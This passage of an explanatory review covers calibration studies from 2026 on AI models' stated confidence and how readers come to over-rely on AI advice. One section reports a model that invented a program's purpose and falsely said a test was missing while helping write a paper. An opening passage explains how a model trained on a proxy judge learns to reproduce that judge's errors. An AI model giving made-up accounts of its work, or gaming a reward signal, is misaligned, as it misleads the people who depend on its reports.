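Token probability helped somewhat, and another model's judgment hardly changed the result. Agreement made confidence worse, perhaps partly because that version trained only on right answers and so had no examples of mistakes paired with low confidence. The test may also understate the value of the judge model, which gave its highest mark only to right answers with sound reasoning, because a benchmark that checks only final answers gives no credit for detecting a bad argument behind a right answer.

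A model trained on a substitute signal learns to predict that signal, including its errors. If a judge model approves 90% of a certain kind of persuasive but false answer, the model earns the highest reward by reporting 90% confidence in such answers. Its calibration would look perfect if the same judge graded the answers.

Formal proofs are a better substitute because a proof assistant such as Lean checks the steps themselves. If z recorded whether Lean accepted a proof, RLCR's formula would reward a model for accurately predicting whether the steps were valid. It would not reward the model for predicting whether the formal statement expressed the intended problem.

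## Confidence reports from frontier models in 2026, and how readers take them

Most experiments that rewarded models for accurate confidence used small models, but most people use much larger commercial ones. Outsiders can test how accurate those models' stated confidence is, and two studies from autumn 2026 did so, one with financial documents and one with a puzzle about who wrote what. Other researchers have studied readers, because an accurate confidence report helps only if readers respond to it.

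### Six models in a data room

In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested one leading model from each of six companies on the work of a junior financial analyst. Each model searched a "data room", a folder of invented company filings, credit memos, committee minutes and investment rules, to answer 41 questions. One question is whether a fund may buy more of a security. To answer it, a model has to find the rules in force on the right date, the limit they set, and the fund's current value.

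Every model attempted each question three times with only the relevant documents in the folder and three times with the full room. Each attempt had to end with an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100, and a list of the files the model had used. The average confidence in the table combines the paper's figures for separate confidence levels.

| Model | Relevant documents: right | Relevant documents: average confidence | Full room: right | Full room: average confidence |
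|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.9% | 98.5% | 78.9% | 97.7% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 89.4% | 91.8% | 77.9% | 88.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.4% | 91.5% | 80.5% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 87.0% | 92.4% | 74.0% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 99.9% | 67.5% | 93.8% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 82.9% | 95.6% | 74.0% | 94.5% |

The averages leave out 14 full-room answers that had no confidence figure, all of which were wrong. All six models were overconfident in both settings. Overconfidence was worse in the full room because accuracy fell more than confidence did.

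Sánchez compares GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 on answers given with at least 90% confidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence on these answers and was right about 82% of the time. Fable 5 was close to calibrated with the relevant documents (94.5% stated, 94.8% correct) and mildly overconfident in the full room (93.5% stated, 88.9% correct).

GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence hardly changed with difficulty. When given only the relevant documents, it reported at least 90% confidence in every answer. It was right every time on questions designed to need two linked look-ups, but only two thirds of the time on those designed to need five. In the full room, it sometimes used up its search budget and then had to answer. Only 11 of these 25 forced answers were right, but it reported at least 90% confidence in at least 20 of them.

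The same habit looks like excellent calibration on an easier test. Sánchez also gave five of the six models 102 questions about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol got 97.1% of them right with an average confidence of 97.9%. Fable 5 got the same share right, but its confidence averaged 89.3%, so it was underconfident.

### Finding the wrong answers

The next table shows how well each model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones in the full room. The AUROC values are approximate because answers in the same confidence band (below 60, 60–79, 80–89, or 90–100) count as ties.

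| Model | Right at 90% confidence or more | Right below 90% | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96 of 118 (81%) | 1 of 5 (20%) | 0.57 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 72 of 81 (89%) | 23 of 37 (62%) | 0.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 78 of 85 (92%) | 21 of 37 (57%) | 0.76 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 71 of 76 (93%) | 20 of 47 (43%) | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82 of 103 (80%) | 1 of 11 (9%) | 0.66 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 79 of 101 (78%) | 12 of 22 (55%) | 0.60 |

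Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 did better on these counts than Fable 5, which Sánchez describes as the model with the best-separated confidence levels. Qwen3.8-Max was 11 points overconfident on average, but a reader who checked only the 47 answers it gave with less than 90% confidence would have found 27 of its 32 errors. A reader who did the same for GPT-5.6 Sol would have found 4 of its 26 errors.

Across the six models, 72% of the wrong answers that had a confidence figure were given at 80% confidence or more, and only 9% at less than 50%. No model declined to answer, but the required format included no option to decline.

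The six models tended to fail on the same questions, and the average correlation between two models' results was 0.43. Checking an answer with a second company's model is therefore a weaker test than it may seem.

### What depends on the grader

The grading program searched each reply for the text of the answer key, so it could reject "$8.4M" when the key had "$8.4 million". Sánchez found that accepting such equivalents would turn 46 of the 1,468 answers from wrong to right. If these were spread evenly, accuracy would rise by about three points, far less than GPT-5.6 Sol's gap of 16 to 19 points.

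A more thorough regrading, done provisionally by AI, changed the findings more. It lowered the share of wrong answers that models gave with at least 80% confidence from 72% to about 50%, and the correlation between models' results from 0.43 to 0.21. The extent of the overconfidence is therefore uncertain, but confident errors were common under every version of the grading.

Sánchez also reviewed 84 answers without knowing which model had written them. This review and related checks showed that two of the 41 questions were defective. For a third, the answer key required a detail outside the question, so only the three models that happened to include it ever scored. With the two defective questions removed, the drop in accuracy between giving models only the relevant documents and giving them the full room was statistically clear for two models instead of four.

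The paper does not rank the models, and its sample is too small to support a ranking. Three attempts at the same question are not independent, so each model's results rest on 41 questions from one invented folder. Sánchez, the only author, works for a company, Toryx, and nobody else has yet confirmed the figures. The name of the paper's "confident wrong" rate can mislead readers, because the rate counts every wrong answer a model gave without being forced to answer, whatever confidence it stated.

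One confidence figure for a whole reply may not be enough, as an incident during the writing of the paper shows. Fable 5, which was helping with the work, presented accurate tables from the results. In the same tone, it invented the purpose of one program and claimed that the paper had no test of long chains of look-ups. Sánchez noticed the inconsistencies and checked the files. This is a single case, but a reader who had confirmed the tables might well have trusted the rest.

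### Guessing a writer's age

Confidence can be even less useful on a task where the obvious clue is misleading. In Lee's study, run over three days in July 2026, six models matched three short answers about happiness to writers aged 17, 28 and 45. The study produced 3,225 scored responses from 1,075 sessions. Some prompts gave no background, while others said the answers came from a survey or a community-college biology final, or reminded the model that writers adapt to their audience.

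Lee calculated the correlation between confidence and correctness for each model, pooling four versions of the matching task. A positive correlation means that higher confidence went with right answers. The correlation was +0.12 for Claude Fable 5 and close to zero for GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o it was negative, from −0.14 to −0.27. If a company sent only these three models' least confident matches to a human checker, those matches would tend to be correct more often than the ones left unchecked.

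The calculation treats a model's three choices as independent, but the model had to use each age once, so two choices determined the third. The smaller correlations, for Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were only just statistically significant and might not remain so after a correction for this.

The study is also limited because all the correlations come from the same three passages. A model that was surest about the one passage it usually got wrong could have a negative correlation for that reason alone. Passages this misleading may also be rare in ordinary work. In the data room, Gemini 3.1 Pro's higher confidence went with correct answers, since 80% of its answers at 90% confidence or above were right, compared with only one of the 11 below that level.

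Lee concludes that stated confidence is a better indicator of which model produced an answer than of whether the answer is right. That fits Lee's task well, but a model's typical confidence changes from task to task. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 62% in Lee's task, the lowest of the six models, but about 98% in the data room. When Lee's prompt gave no background, the model's average confidence (64%) almost equalled its accuracy (63%), but this didn't help a reader tell its right matches from its wrong ones.

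A small change in the prompt could also change accuracy without a comparable change in confidence. Mentioning the biology final lowered Fable 5's accuracy from 94% to 69%. Its confidence had a standard deviation of only 7 points across all the matching sessions, so it can't have fallen by 25 points in a third of them.

### Missing caveats in everyday answers

Most chatbot users see no confidence percentage, so their only signal is whether a reply includes a warning where one is needed. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, examines this kind of signal. Full Fact's staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. They then marked several chatbots' replies to 22 of the questions by hand, partly on whether each reply communicated uncertainty.

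Many of the answers were accurate and reliable. But the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. Without a caveat, such a reply sounds more certain than it should, even if it contains no word like "definitely". Full Fact's method can't measure calibration error because the replies contain no probabilities, but it covers mistakes that a single confidence percentage for the whole answer could easily hide.

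### What readers learn from an explanation

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge a model's answer from its explanation. The study later appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers took each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities, using P(True) for the trivia.

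Participants saw the question and the model's explanation of its answer, but no confidence figure, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, not much better than chance, so the explanations did not convey most of the information about correctness in the models' probabilities.

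People also overestimated the models' accuracy, especially on the exam questions. This may be partly because the researchers chose questions spread over all levels of the models' internal confidence, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone who knew from experience that a chatbot is usually right would have trusted it too much on this set. Overestimating accuracy in this way can't explain the low AUROC, which depends only on the order of the estimates.

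A second experiment varied the explanations. Each began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by long reasoning, short reasoning or none. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no reasoning.

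The stated certainty strongly affected people's estimates, which were lowest after "not sure" and highest after "sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matches its internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the wording happened to fit, such as "I am not sure" on an answer with low internal confidence. These estimates were better calibrated than the ones people gave after reading the models' default explanations, and they better separated right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used a system that matched its wording to its confidence every time, so the experiment can't show how people would come to treat such a system.

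Better estimates didn't lead to better answers. Participants also answered the exam questions themselves, and in 82% of cases they chose the model's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model on the same questions. Matched wording could warn them that an answer was doubtful, but most didn't know enough to find the right one. Readers who can look the answer up might gain more from the same warning.

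Asking a model to sound unsure can also produce bad reasons for doubt. In one question, a moving cart hits another cart and sticks to it, and the model has to identify what the two then have in common. GPT-3.5 correctly chose velocity. Told to sound unsure, it wrote that the carts might have the same speed but different directions, which is impossible for carts that are stuck together.

### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

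Readers must also decide whether they know enough to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro studied this decision in five experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026). Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult the model Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers chose these questions because the model almost always got them wrong.

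In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6%. In a repeat, the figures were 44% and 3%. The second study also asked participants to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Half of them earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost money for declining.

| Group | Declined | Right | Average confidence |
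|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no money at stake | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, money at stake | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI available, money at stake | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

With no money at stake, people without AI were right on 28% of the questions and had an average confidence of about 30, so on average they were nearly calibrated. People who could consult the model were about 66 points overconfident.

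As in AA-Omniscience, answering was worthwhile on average only when the chance of being right was above 50%. People with AI believed their chance was well above that, so it made sense for them to answer, but they were wrong about their chances and lost money. The third study reminded people of the payments before every question. Of all the questions, those without AI declined 41% and got 27% right, losing about half a cent per question. Those with AI declined 8% and got 16% right, losing 6 cents per question.

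Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants couldn't have known that the researchers had picked questions the model would fail. Anyone who had found chatbots reliable about films had some reason to trust this one. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often got all but the hardest questions right. As with the filter behind *Humanity's Last Exam*, choosing questions that a model fails can make reasonable trust look excessive. The experiments measure how people behave when advice is wrong, not how often AI misleads them in everyday use.

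The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence that people relied too much on the AI. When no money was at stake, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly without AI and 9.2% with it, so some people with AI must have got questions wrong that they would have got right alone. Putting money at stake made people consult the model slightly less often (on 4.9 of the six questions in the second study, down from 5.4), and their accuracy rose.

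Other studies had similar results. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that Wharton researchers found people accepted wrong AI answers about 80% of the time. HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that people did better with ChatGPT but overestimated how well they had done, and that those who knew more about AI were no better at judging their own performance.

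In the last of the five experiments, the model's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in many search engines. With no money at stake, people shown the answers declined to answer only 1% of the questions, compared with 35% for those without AI. None of the experiments varied how certain the advice sounded, and IBM Think, which interviewed Capraro, notes that they offer no evidence on whether uncertainty labels would help. The participants in Steyvers's study became less confident when an explanation began with "I am not sure", but nobody asked them whether they would rather not answer.
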